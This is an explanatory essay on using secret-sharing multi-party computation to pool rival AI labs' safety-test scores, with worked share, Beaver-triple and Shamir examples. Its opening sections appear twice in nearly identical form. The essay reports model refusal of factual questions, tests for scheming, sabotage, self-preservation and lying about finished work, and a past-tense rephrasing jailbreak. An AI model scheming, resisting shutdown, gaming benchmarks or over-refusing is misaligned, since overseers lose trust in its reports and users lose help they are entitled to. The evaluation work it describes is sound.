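# Secret-Sharing Multi-Party Computation for Checking AI Safety Claims Across Competing Labs

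## What labs would check, and what they will not share

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the agreed output. Four companies could use it to find their average salary without any of them disclosing its own. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could use it to combine the results of their safety tests. They test their own models and sometimes one another's, and they get different results, but they have commercial and legal reasons to keep the details from competitors. The usefulness of a combined result would depend first on what the labs measured.

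### Evaluations, claims and secrets

A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves in situations where bad behaviour would matter. The tester writes prompts, which may be single requests or whole simulated scenarios, runs the model on them, and keeps transcripts of what the model did. A grader then marks each transcript using grading rules. The grader is often a second AI model, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. The marks together give a score, such as the percentage of dangerous requests the model refused. The evaluation data consists of the prompts, transcripts, grading rules and scores.

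A safety claim is a statement by a lab about a model's behaviour or risk that a test could support or contradict, such as "This model refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests". "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, because no test result would count against it.

Outsiders see little of the evaluation data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this secrecy is legitimate, and the reasons differ from item to item. A developer that knows the exact prompts can train its model to pass them, after which the score means very little. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is also a working attack on that model. Transcripts may contain dangerous answers, and they can be used for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Some labs withhold the model's written reasoning even from government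 testers. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and they had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Even scores are sensitive, because a low score shows a competitor where a model fails. It also creates a legal problem. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a column for investors, argues that a lab that releases a model after a documented outside warning has created a written record of known risk. Unreleased models are the most sensitive, because access to one shows a rival what the lab may release next.

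### The 2025 exchange and the deal that failed

Two labs have tried checking each other in the open. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and set the results beside those of four models of its own: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests covered four areas:

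- whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get past its safeguards;
- whether it invents facts;
- whether it schemes, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about finished work.

Anthropic tested the OpenAI models in simulated scenarios for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. No model appeared seriously misaligned.

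In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to protect a secret password from a user trying to extract it, and both Claude models and o3 got the top score of 1.000. On questions of fact, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful. To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model and averaged the rates. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though the scenarios had been designed to catch scheming by OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models.

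Neither lab had to reveal much to run the tests. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters, to keep them from interfering. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that any paying developer uses. More was disclosed when the results were published. OpenAI included excerpts of Claude's reasoning and described the trick that worked best on it, rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past. It also published some of its own test prompts, including several that had defeated at least five of the seven model set-ups in one test, so any developer can now train against them.

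OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The legally binding agreement would have given each lab API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and barred each from keeping the other's data. Ehsan, working from second-hand coverage, writes that the labs abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His guess, which is plausible, is that showing a rival where its model fails harms a lab immediately, while the safety benefit is spread thinly over everybody.

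### A trusted party that does not exist

The simplest way to define what MPC achieves is to describe the ideal that it imitates. Imagine an official whom every lab trusts completely. Each lab gives the official its number in private. The official computes the function that the labs agreed on, announces the result, and forgets the rest. If the inputs are *x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>, *x*<sub>C</sub> and *x*<sub>D</sub> and the function is *f*, then everyone learns

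*y* = *f*(*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>, *x*<sub>C</sub>, *x*<sub>D</sub>)

and no lab learns anything more than it could work out from *y* and its own input.

Competing labs are unlikely to agree on such an official, so an MPC protocol replaces the official with messages that the parties exchange among themselves. Cryptographers consider a protocol secure if an adversary who attacks it can learn and disrupt no more than they could if the parties used the official. The protocols relevant here use secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces so that nobody with an incomplete set can tell what the number was.

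The technical term "adversary" means whoever controls the dishonest participants, whether that is one lab or several colluding. A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, for example by storing every message and analysing it afterwards. An active adversary may also break the protocol by sending altered messages to shift the result or by stopping halfway through. Protection against active adversaries requires more computation and communication, so the labs have a practical reason to decide which kind they expect to face.

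A protocol that only imitates the imaginary official cannot stop a lab from entering a false score at the start, because the official would accept a false score as readily as a true one. Imitating the official also does not limit how much the announced result reveals.

### Four labs, one model

Suppose lab A claims that its released model refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Labs A, B, C and D each test this privately and get refusal rates of 97, 91, 90 and 82 per cent. No lab wants to show the others its prompts or transcripts, and B, C and D would rather not accuse a competitor openly.

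The official could announce that the average is 90, that the average is below 95, or that three labs measured below 95. These are the outputs of three different functions, which reveal different amounts about the inputs. Any of the three would make A's claim look doubtful, and nobody would learn from the official that D was the lab with 82.

This is easily confused with another use of the same arithmetic, in which each lab tests its *own* model and the labs pool the results. Suppose the four figures are the refusal rates of four different models. The average is still 90, but it now describes the industry. It could show whether refusal rates are rising from year to year, which is worth knowing. It cannot verify A's claim, though it could look a lot like verification in a press release. If A's and D's figures were swapped, so that A's model refused 82 per cent and D's refused 97, A's claim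 would change from true to false, but the average would stay the same.

To pool verdicts on A's model, B, C and D must be able to run it. This is not much of an obstacle for released models. In a summer 2026 study of misbehaving AI agents, Anthropic (2026) ran its simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as its own. If the model is unreleased, A would have to give its rivals access to it, and MPC does not help with that. MPC hides the numbers that the tests produce, but somebody still has to run the tests. Yet a check could do the most good before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk wanted rival labs to review models at that point. The deal that OpenAI and Anthropic drafted would not have allowed this.

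Hiding the individual scores doesn't remove the legal worry either. If the labs jointly announce 90 against lab A's claim of 95, lab A has received a documented warning, no matter whose tests produced the result.

### What the labs must agree on first

The average of 97, 91, 90 and 82 is meaningful only if the four labs measured the same thing. OpenAI acknowledged that its 2025 results did not allow exact comparisons between the two companies' models, and its report is detailed enough to show what the labs in the example would have to agree on.

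The labs need to check the same claim, down to what counts as a refusal. OpenAI's automatic grader judged two answers to a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away families, the elderly and people with disabilities. It passed Claude Sonnet 4, which declined and offered lawful criteria, but failed Claude Opus 4, which set out lawful criteria and the landlord's duties under the Fair Housing Act without first refusing. After reading many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap in jailbreak resistance between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. Lab D's 82 might have a similarly mundane cause.

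The scoring scale matters as much. OpenAI's main jailbreak score averages only the 10 per cent of attempts that produced the most harmful answers. A model that answers 95 per cent of prompts safely and fails completely on the other 5 per cent has a plain refusal rate of 95 per cent, but it scores 50 on OpenAI's scale because half of its worst tenth are failures. Averaging one lab's 95 with another lab's 50 would give a meaningless result, and nobody would notice because MPC hides the inputs.

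Labs change their models and the software around them all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to include explicit assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. A pooled score likewise needs to be tied to an exact model version and given an expiry date.

Test conditions are the longest item. The labs have to settle whether the model may reason before it answers, whether it may use tools, which outside filters are on, and where the operator's instructions go. In one OpenAI test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and GPT-4.1 did rather poorly. Its score rose above 0.75 when the testers also used the "developer message", a separate channel for instructions that OpenAI's models offer and Claude's do not.

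The agreement should also set the number of prompts. If the true refusal rate of A's model is 95 per cent and a lab tries 100 independent prompts, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, so lab B's result of 91 per cent could be bad luck. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and luck is no longer a serious explanation. The prompts can stay secret and differ from lab to lab, as long as they all follow one specification of topics and difficulty. Using different prompts also helps because A cannot train on questions it has never seen.

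### Cotra's objection

All this assumes that labs make claims precise enough to test. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are far too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks. She concludes that the field first needs much more evidence, published in enough detail that outside scientists can form their own views.

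The reply is that narrow claims can be standardised even if broad ones cannot. Four labs could test, and possibly disprove, a claim such as "Version 3.1 of this model, with reasoning on and outside filters off, refuses at least 95 per cent of 1,000 prompts written to this specification and graded by these rules." This seems right to me for refusals, and standardisation would probably work for some other behaviours that testers can count.

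## What labs would check, and what they will not share

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. For instance, four companies could use it to find their average salary without any of them disclosing its own. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could use MPC to combine the results of their safety tests. They test their own models and sometimes one another's, get different results, and have commercial and legal reasons to keep the details from their competitors. How useful the combined number would be depends first on what the labs measured.

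### Evaluations, claims and secrets

A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves in situations where bad behaviour would matter. The tester writes prompts, which may be single requests or simulated scenarios, runs the model on them, and keeps the transcripts. Each transcript is then graded against a set of rules, often by a second AI model because there are too many transcripts for people to read. The grades are combined into a score, such as the percentage of dangerous requests the model refused. The evaluation data consists of the prompts, transcripts, grading rules and scores.

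A safety claim is a statement by a lab about a model's behaviour or risk that a test could support or contradict, such as "This model refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests". A statement like "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, because no test result would count against it.

Outsiders see little of the evaluation data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that much of this secrecy is legitimate. A developer that knows the exact prompts can train its model to pass them, after which the score means very little. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is also a working attack on that model. Transcripts may contain the dangerous answer, and they can be used for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Even government testers do not always see a model's full written reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment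 Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute and had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Even scores are sensitive, because a low score shows a competitor where a model fails. It also creates a legal problem. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a column for investors, argues that a lab that releases a model after a documented outside warning has created a written record of known risk. Unreleased models are the most sensitive, because access to one shows a rival what the lab plans to release.

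### The 2025 exchange and the deal that failed

Two labs have tried checking each other in the open. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and set the results beside those of four models of its own: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests covered four areas:

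- whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get past its safeguards;
- whether it invents facts;
- whether it schemes, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about finished work.

Anthropic tested the OpenAI models in simulated scenarios for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. No model appeared seriously misaligned. VentureBeat noted that in both labs' separate tests, models that reason before answering generally resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1.

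In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to protect a secret password from a user trying to extract it, and both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful. To measure scheming, OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model and averaged the rates. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though its testers had built most of the scenarios to expose scheming in OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models.

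Neither lab had to reveal much for these tests. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the model to keep them from interfering, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, the interface that outside developers use. OpenAI revealed more when it published its results, which included excerpts of Claude's reasoning and the trick that worked best on it, rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past. It also published some of its own test prompts, which any developer can now train against, including several that had each defeated most of the models in one test.

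OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as negotiating legal terms for a second round. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan, working from second-hand coverage, writes that the labs abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He guesses, plausibly, that showing a rival where your model breaks harms the lab immediately, while the safety benefit is diffuse.

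### A trusted party that does not exist

The simplest way to define what MPC achieves is to describe the ideal that it imitates. Imagine an official whom every lab trusts completely. Each lab gives the official its number in private. The official computes the function that the labs agreed on, announces the result, and forgets the rest. If the four labs' numbers are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and the function is *f*, then everyone learns

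*y* = *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*)

and no lab learns anything more than it could work out from *y* and its own number.

Outside assessors and special hardware can partly replace a trusted official. An MPC protocol needs no official, because the parties reach the same result by exchanging messages among themselves. Cryptographers consider a protocol secure if an adversary who attacks it can learn and disrupt no more than they could with the official in place. The protocols relevant here use secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces so that nobody who holds an incomplete set can tell what the number was.

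"Adversary" is the technical term for whoever controls the dishonest participants, whether one lab or several colluding. A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, for example by storing every message and analysing it later. An active adversary may also break the protocol, by sending altered messages to shift the result or by stopping partway through. Protection against active adversaries requires more computation and communication, so the labs have to decide how much misconduct to expect from one another.

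A lab could still enter a false score at the start. The imaginary official would accept it, so a protocol that only imitates the official will accept it too. Imitating the official also does not limit how much the announced result itself reveals.

### Four labs, one model

Suppose lab A has released a model and claims it refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Labs A, B, C and D each measure the refusal rate privately and get 97, 91, 90 and 82 per cent. (The labs and figures are fictional.) No lab wants to show the others its prompts or transcripts, and B, C and D would rather not be identified as accusing a competitor.

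The official could announce the average, which is 90. The official could instead announce only whether the average reaches 95, which it does not, or how many labs measured less than 95, which is three. These are different functions, and each reveals a different amount about the inputs. Any of them makes A's claim look doubtful without the official telling anyone that D measured 82.

The same arithmetic has another use, easily confused with this one, in which each lab tests its *own* model and the labs pool the results. If the four figures were the refusal rates of four different models, the average would still be 90, but it would describe the industry as a whole. It could usefully show whether refusal rates are rising from year to year, but it could not verify A's claim. If A's and D's figures were swapped, so that A's model refused 82 per cent and D's refused 97, A's claim would go from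 true to false and the average would not change. In a press release, an industry average like this could still look a lot like verification.

To pool verdicts on A's model, B, C and D must be able to run it. This is not much of an obstacle for released models. Anthropic (2026), in a study of misbehaving AI agents, ran its simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as its own. With an unreleased model, A would have to give its rivals access, and MPC doesn't help with that because it hides the test results but somebody still has to run the tests. Yet a check could do the most good before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk wanted rival labs to review models at that point. The deal that OpenAI and Anthropic drafted would not have allowed such reviews.

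Hiding the individual scores doesn't remove the legal worry either. If lab A claims a score of 95 and the labs jointly announce 90, lab A has received a documented warning, regardless of whose tests produced the 90.

### What the labs must agree on first

The average of 97, 91, 90 and 82 is meaningful only if the four labs measured the same thing. OpenAI acknowledged that its 2025 results did not allow exact comparisons between the two companies' models, and its account is detailed enough to show what labs A to D would have to agree on.

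The labs need to check the same claim, using the same definition of a refusal. OpenAI's automatic grader judged two answers to a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away old people, people with disabilities and families with babies. It scored Claude Sonnet 4's answer as a success because the model declined and pointed to lawful criteria, but scored Claude Opus 4's as a failure because the model set out lawful criteria and the landlord's legal duties without refusing. After reviewing many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap in jailbreak resistance between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. Lab D's 82 might have a similar cause.

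The scoring scale matters as much. OpenAI's main jailbreak score averages only the 10 per cent of attempts that produced the most harmful answers. A model that answers 95 per cent of prompts safely and fails completely on the other 5 per cent has a plain refusal rate of 95 per cent, but it scores 50 on OpenAI's scale because half of its worst tenth are failures. Averaging one lab's 95 with another lab's 50 would produce a meaningless number, and nobody would notice because MPC hides the inputs.

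Labs keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. A pooled score needs to follow the same rule and state which version of each model it covers.

The labs have the most to settle about test conditions: whether the model may reason before it answers, whether it may use tools, which outside filters are on, and where the operator's instructions go. In one OpenAI test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and GPT-4.1 did less well than the reasoning models. Its score rose above 0.75 when the testers also put instructions in the "developer message", a separate channel that OpenAI's models offer and Claude's do not.

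The agreement should also set the number of prompts. If A's model has a true refusal rate of 95 per cent and a lab tries 100 independent prompts, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, so lab B's result of 91 per cent could be chance. With 1,000 prompts the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. The prompts can stay secret and differ from lab to lab, as long as they all follow one specification of topics and difficulty. Using different prompts is an advantage, because A cannot train on questions it has never seen.

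### Cotra's objection

All this assumes that labs make claims precise enough to test. In the September 2026 essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR writes that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are far too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on benchmarks. Cotra concludes that the field needs to produce far more evidence before it talks about verification.

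Labs can standardise narrow claims even though they cannot standardise broad ones. For example, four labs could test this claim and find it false: "This version of the model, with reasoning on and outside filters off, refuses at least 95 per cent of 1,000 prompts that follow this specification, under these grading rules." This approach works for refusals, and probably for other behaviours that testers can count. It does not address Cotra's greatest worry, because a model could refuse every dangerous request and still be one that humans cannot control.

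Her essay also raises a harder problem for MPC, because she wants evaluators to publish their evidence, partly so that outside scientists can judge their work. MPC hides that evidence by design, and nobody who sees the average of 90 can tell whether D's 82 came from a careful test or a sloppy one. But Cotra also says that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, and that attempts at private exchange between labs have proved difficult. Pooling scores requires them to reveal much less, and makes most sense for narrow claims, where a bad result would be a reason to demand the transcripts.

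Someone would have to write the specification. OpenAI asked for more standardisation of tests after the 2025 exchange, and a planned industry organisation might supply it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the organisation as modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A more detailed Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), puts the launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. The organisation's listed tasks include supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and accrediting auditors. The founders had not yet decided whether it would run tests itself.

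## Splitting scores into shares and adding them

After labs A, B, C and D have run their tests, they can add up their scores using additive secret sharing. Each lab splits its score into random numbers, called shares, that sum to the score. It sends each share to a different computing server, which holds shares and runs the protocol. In the simplest arrangement, each lab operates one server.

The arithmetic is modular. The labs agree on a public number *q*, the modulus, and keep only the remainder after dividing by *q*, much as a clock does with hours. To share a score *x* among *m* servers, a lab draws *m* − 1 numbers independently and uniformly from 0 to *q* − 1, and then computes the last share so that the total comes out right:

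*s*<sub>m</sub> = *x* − (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>m−1</sub>) mod *q*

Suppose *q* = 1,000 and A's score is 97. A draws 412, 305 and 88, which add up to 805. The last share has to be 97 − 805 = −708, which is 292 modulo 1,000. The four shares sum to 1,097, which is 97 modulo 1,000. A keeps 412 on its own server and sends the other three to B, C and D.

### Why three shares out of four reveal nothing

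Suppose B, C and D pool the shares A sent them (305, 88 and 292), which total 685. The missing share is 412 if A's score is 97, and 397 if it is 82. A was equally likely to end up with either share, so the three labs have learned nothing about A's score.

In general, for any secret *x* and any values of *m* − 1 of the shares, exactly one value of the remaining share brings the total to *x*. There are therefore *q*<sup>m−1</sup> ways to share *x*, one for each way of filling in those *m* − 1 shares, and the lab's procedure picks each with equal probability. Since this is true for every *x*, any *m* − 1 shares are uniformly random whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it, and neither does any smaller set. *Lecture 23* (Kalai, 2025), a set of MIT course notes, puts the same argument another way for strings of bits, saying that it doesn't matter which share the lab computes last,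 so any share can be treated as the one that isn't chosen at random.

The proof holds however much computing power the other labs have, but it requires modular arithmetic. If A used ordinary arithmetic, it might send one server a random number from 0 to 999 and the other server its score minus that number. A server that received −950 would then know that the score was at most 49.

### Adding the scores

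The other three labs share their scores in the same way. Each column in this table is what one server holds.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D | Sum mod 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 412 | 305 | 88 | 292 | 97 |
| B's score | 650 | 127 | 903 | 411 | 91 |
| C's score | 238 | 716 | 519 | 617 | 90 |
| D's score | 861 | 54 | 330 | 837 | 82 |
| Column total | 161 | 202 | 840 | 157 | 360 |

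Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The four totals sum to 1,360, which is 360 modulo 1,000, and anyone can divide 360 by 4 to get the mean of 90. This works because addition does not care about order: adding by column and then across gives the same result as adding by row and then down. The published totals are themselves a random sharing of 360, so they give away nothing except 360. (That is still something. D can subtract its own 82 and learn that the other three scores add up to 278, an effect that Tsao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Private Location Sharing for Decentralized Routing services*, illustrate with a sum of three numbers.)

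The labs still need ordinary encryption for messages between servers. An eavesdropper who could read all the traffic would see the 650, 238 and 861 on their way to A's server, subtract them from the published 161, and get A's missing 412.

### Decimals, wrap-around and weights

Test scores often include fractions, but shares must be whole numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, in which every lab multiplies its score by the same agreed factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 10, a score of 97.4 becomes 974. Programmers tend to use a power of two as the factor.

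The modulus then has to grow too. Suppose the unrounded scores are 97.4, 91.2, 90.3 and 82.1. Their encoded values add up to 3,610, which is 610 modulo 1,000, so the labs would announce a mean refusal rate of 15.25 per cent instead of 90.25, and their software would not report an error. To prevent this, *q* must exceed the largest possible result, here 4 × 100 × 10 = 4,000. Intermediate values can wrap around harmlessly as long as the final one fits. Labs would probably choose 2<sup>64</sup>, about 18 billion billion, because processors already do their arithmetic modulo that number. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of MPC protocols, gives this match with the hardware as a main advantage of such moduli.

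A plain mean counts a lab that tried 100 prompts as heavily as one that tried 1,000. If the numbers of prompts are public, the servers can weight the scores by them without exchanging any messages, because multiplying every share of a secret by a public constant multiplies the secret by that constant. For example, tripling A's shares modulo 1,000 gives 236, 915, 264 and 876. These sum to 2,291, which is 291 modulo 1,000, or three times A's secret, 97. The servers can also add a public constant without exchanging messages, but only one server should add it to its share, because if all four did, it would be counted four times.

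If the labs want to hide their prompt counts, each can split two numbers into shares, the number of prompts it tried and the number its model refused. Suppose labs A, B, C and D tried 1,000, 500, 200 and 100 prompts, and their models refused 970, 455, 180 and 82 of them. The servers open the two totals, 1,687 refusals and 1,800 prompts, which give a pooled refusal rate of 93.7 per cent.

That is well above 90 because A, the lab whose claim is under test, ran more than half of the prompts. Weighting by test size is right if the labs' results differ only by chance. But if the labs differ in method or motive, it gives the most influence to whichever lab can afford the most prompts, so it seems safer to me for all the labs to agree to run the same number.

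### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

The mean would also be 90 if all four labs had measured exactly 90, and that would be much stronger evidence against A's claim of 95. So the labs also want a measure of how much they disagree, such as the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring requires multiplying two secret numbers, which the labs can't do by adding up columns.

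With two servers, the product of the secrets *x* and *y* is

(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>

The first server can compute *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> and the second *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>, but *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> each need a share from both servers. If one server sent its share to the other, the other could work out the secret. With four servers, 12 of the 16 terms need shares from two different servers.

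The standard solution comes from Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*. It is to multiply random numbers in advance and correct the answer afterwards. A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all three in shared form, so that no one knows any of them. The servers then multiply *x* by *y* as follows:

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*, and publishes both results.
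2. Everyone adds these up and learns *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*.
3. Each server multiplies its share of *b* by *d* and its share of *a* by *e*, and adds both to its share of *c*. One server also adds *de*.

The new shares sum to *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*, which simplifies to *xy* after substituting for *d* and *e*. Publishing *d* is harmless because *a* is uniformly random and unknown, so *x* − *a* is uniformly random whatever *x* is.

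The mean of 90 is already public, so for D, server A subtracts 90 from 861, its share of D's score. The four servers now hold shares of 82 − 90 = −8, which is 992 modulo 1,000. To square this value, they multiply it by itself, so *x* and *y* are both 992. The triple is *a* = 346, *b* = 715 and *c* = 390, which is 346 × 715 modulo 1,000.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D | Sum mod 1,000 |
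|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of *x* and of *y* | 771 | 54 | 330 | 837 | 992 |
| Share of *a* | 120 | 508 | 977 | 741 | 346 |
| Share of *b* | 433 | 86 | 254 | 942 | 715 |
| Share of *c* | 667 | 219 | 805 | 699 | 390 |
| Published: *x* − *a* | 651 | 546 | 353 | 96 | 646 |
| Published: *y* − *b* | 338 | 968 | 76 | 895 | 277 |
| Share of *xy* | 567 | 491 | 518 | 488 | 64 |

Server A's last entry, for example, is 646 × 433 + 277 × 120 + 667 + 646 × 277, which leaves 567. The result of 64 is indeed the square of −8, but the servers do not open it, since that would show how far D was from the mean. They repeat the procedure for the other three labs, whose squared distances are 49, 1 and 0, add their shares of all four squares, and open only the sum, 114. The variance is 114 / 4 = 28.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 5.3 percentage points. (Four scores between 0 and 100 can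 produce a sum as high as 10,000, so real labs would need a larger modulus.)

If each lab had tried 1,000 prompts and all had measured the same thing, chance would produce a spread of about one point. A spread of 5.3 means that the labs graded differently, tested under different conditions, or entered scores other than the ones they measured. The variance does not show which of these happened, but it is a reason for the labs not to publish the 90 on its own.

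The servers can get the same figure with less work, and without secret multiplication, if each lab squares its own score locally and shares the square as a second input. The servers add the squares to get 32,514, then compute the variance from the two sums. But this method doesn't check that the second input is the square of the first, so a lab could enter 82 along with a false square that makes the disagreement look smaller. Multiplying inside the protocol prevents this. It is also necessary when the two factors come from different labs or when one of them is a hidden intermediate result.

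### Where the triples come from

The servers must use each triple only once. If they masked C's and D's distances from the mean with the same *a*, anyone could subtract one published value from the other and learn that C scored 8 points higher than D. Beaver called his list of prepared products a "one-time table", comparing it to the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable as long as nobody reuses the key.

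Since triples do not depend on the scores, the servers can make them days ahead. De Viti and colleagues describe two methods. In oblivious transfer, a party picks one of several values held by another, who does not learn which one. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted. Both take far more work than the multiplication. The labs could also pay an outsider to make and distribute the triples, but an outsider who knew *a* and saw the published *x* − *a* could add the two to recover *x*. Hiring one therefore brings back a weaker version of the trusted official.

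The servers exchange very little data in this example. In each multiplication, every server sends two numbers to each of the three others, for a total of 24 numbers, or 96 for all four squares. At 64 bits each, that is less than a kilobyte, not counting the preparation of the triples.

When the labs encode scores as fixed-point numbers by multiplying each by 10, the product of two scores is 100 times too large, and the factor grows with every further multiplication. The protocol in *Towards Vertical Privacy-Preserving Symbolic Regression via Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) scales the result back down after each multiplication. The variance needs only one round of multiplication, so the labs can instead wait and divide the published total by 100.

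### When a server goes offline

Additive sharing works only if every server publishes its total. If D's server crashes before publishing its column total of 157, the sum can't be recovered, because the other three totals are random numbers. A lab that doesn't want the result published can block it by unplugging its server.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, had already solved this with a threshold scheme, in which any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to recover the secret and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. The idea is that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. To let any three of four servers recover a score, a lab hides it as the value at zero of a random quadratic. The modulus has to be a prime number, because recovery may involve division, so take 1,009. A's score could become

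*f*(*z*) = 97 + 350*z* + 214*z*<sup>2</sup> mod 1,009

and the servers receive *f*(1) = 661, *f*(2) = 644, *f*(3) = 46 and *f*(4) = 885. If the fourth server disappears, the other three points still determine the curve, and its value at zero is 3 × 661 − 3 × 644 + 46 = 97. Two servers cannot do this. For every score they might guess, exactly one quadratic passes through that score and their two points, so all scores remain equally likely.

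Addition works as before. Each server adds the shares it holds, and the sum of the four quadratics is another quadratic, whose value at zero is 360. D's score counts even if D's server crashes afterwards. Multiplication is harder because the product of two quadratics has degree four. Determining it takes five points, but the labs have only four servers. Beaver triples avoid this problem by reducing multiplication to adding shares, multiplying them by public constants and opening masked values.

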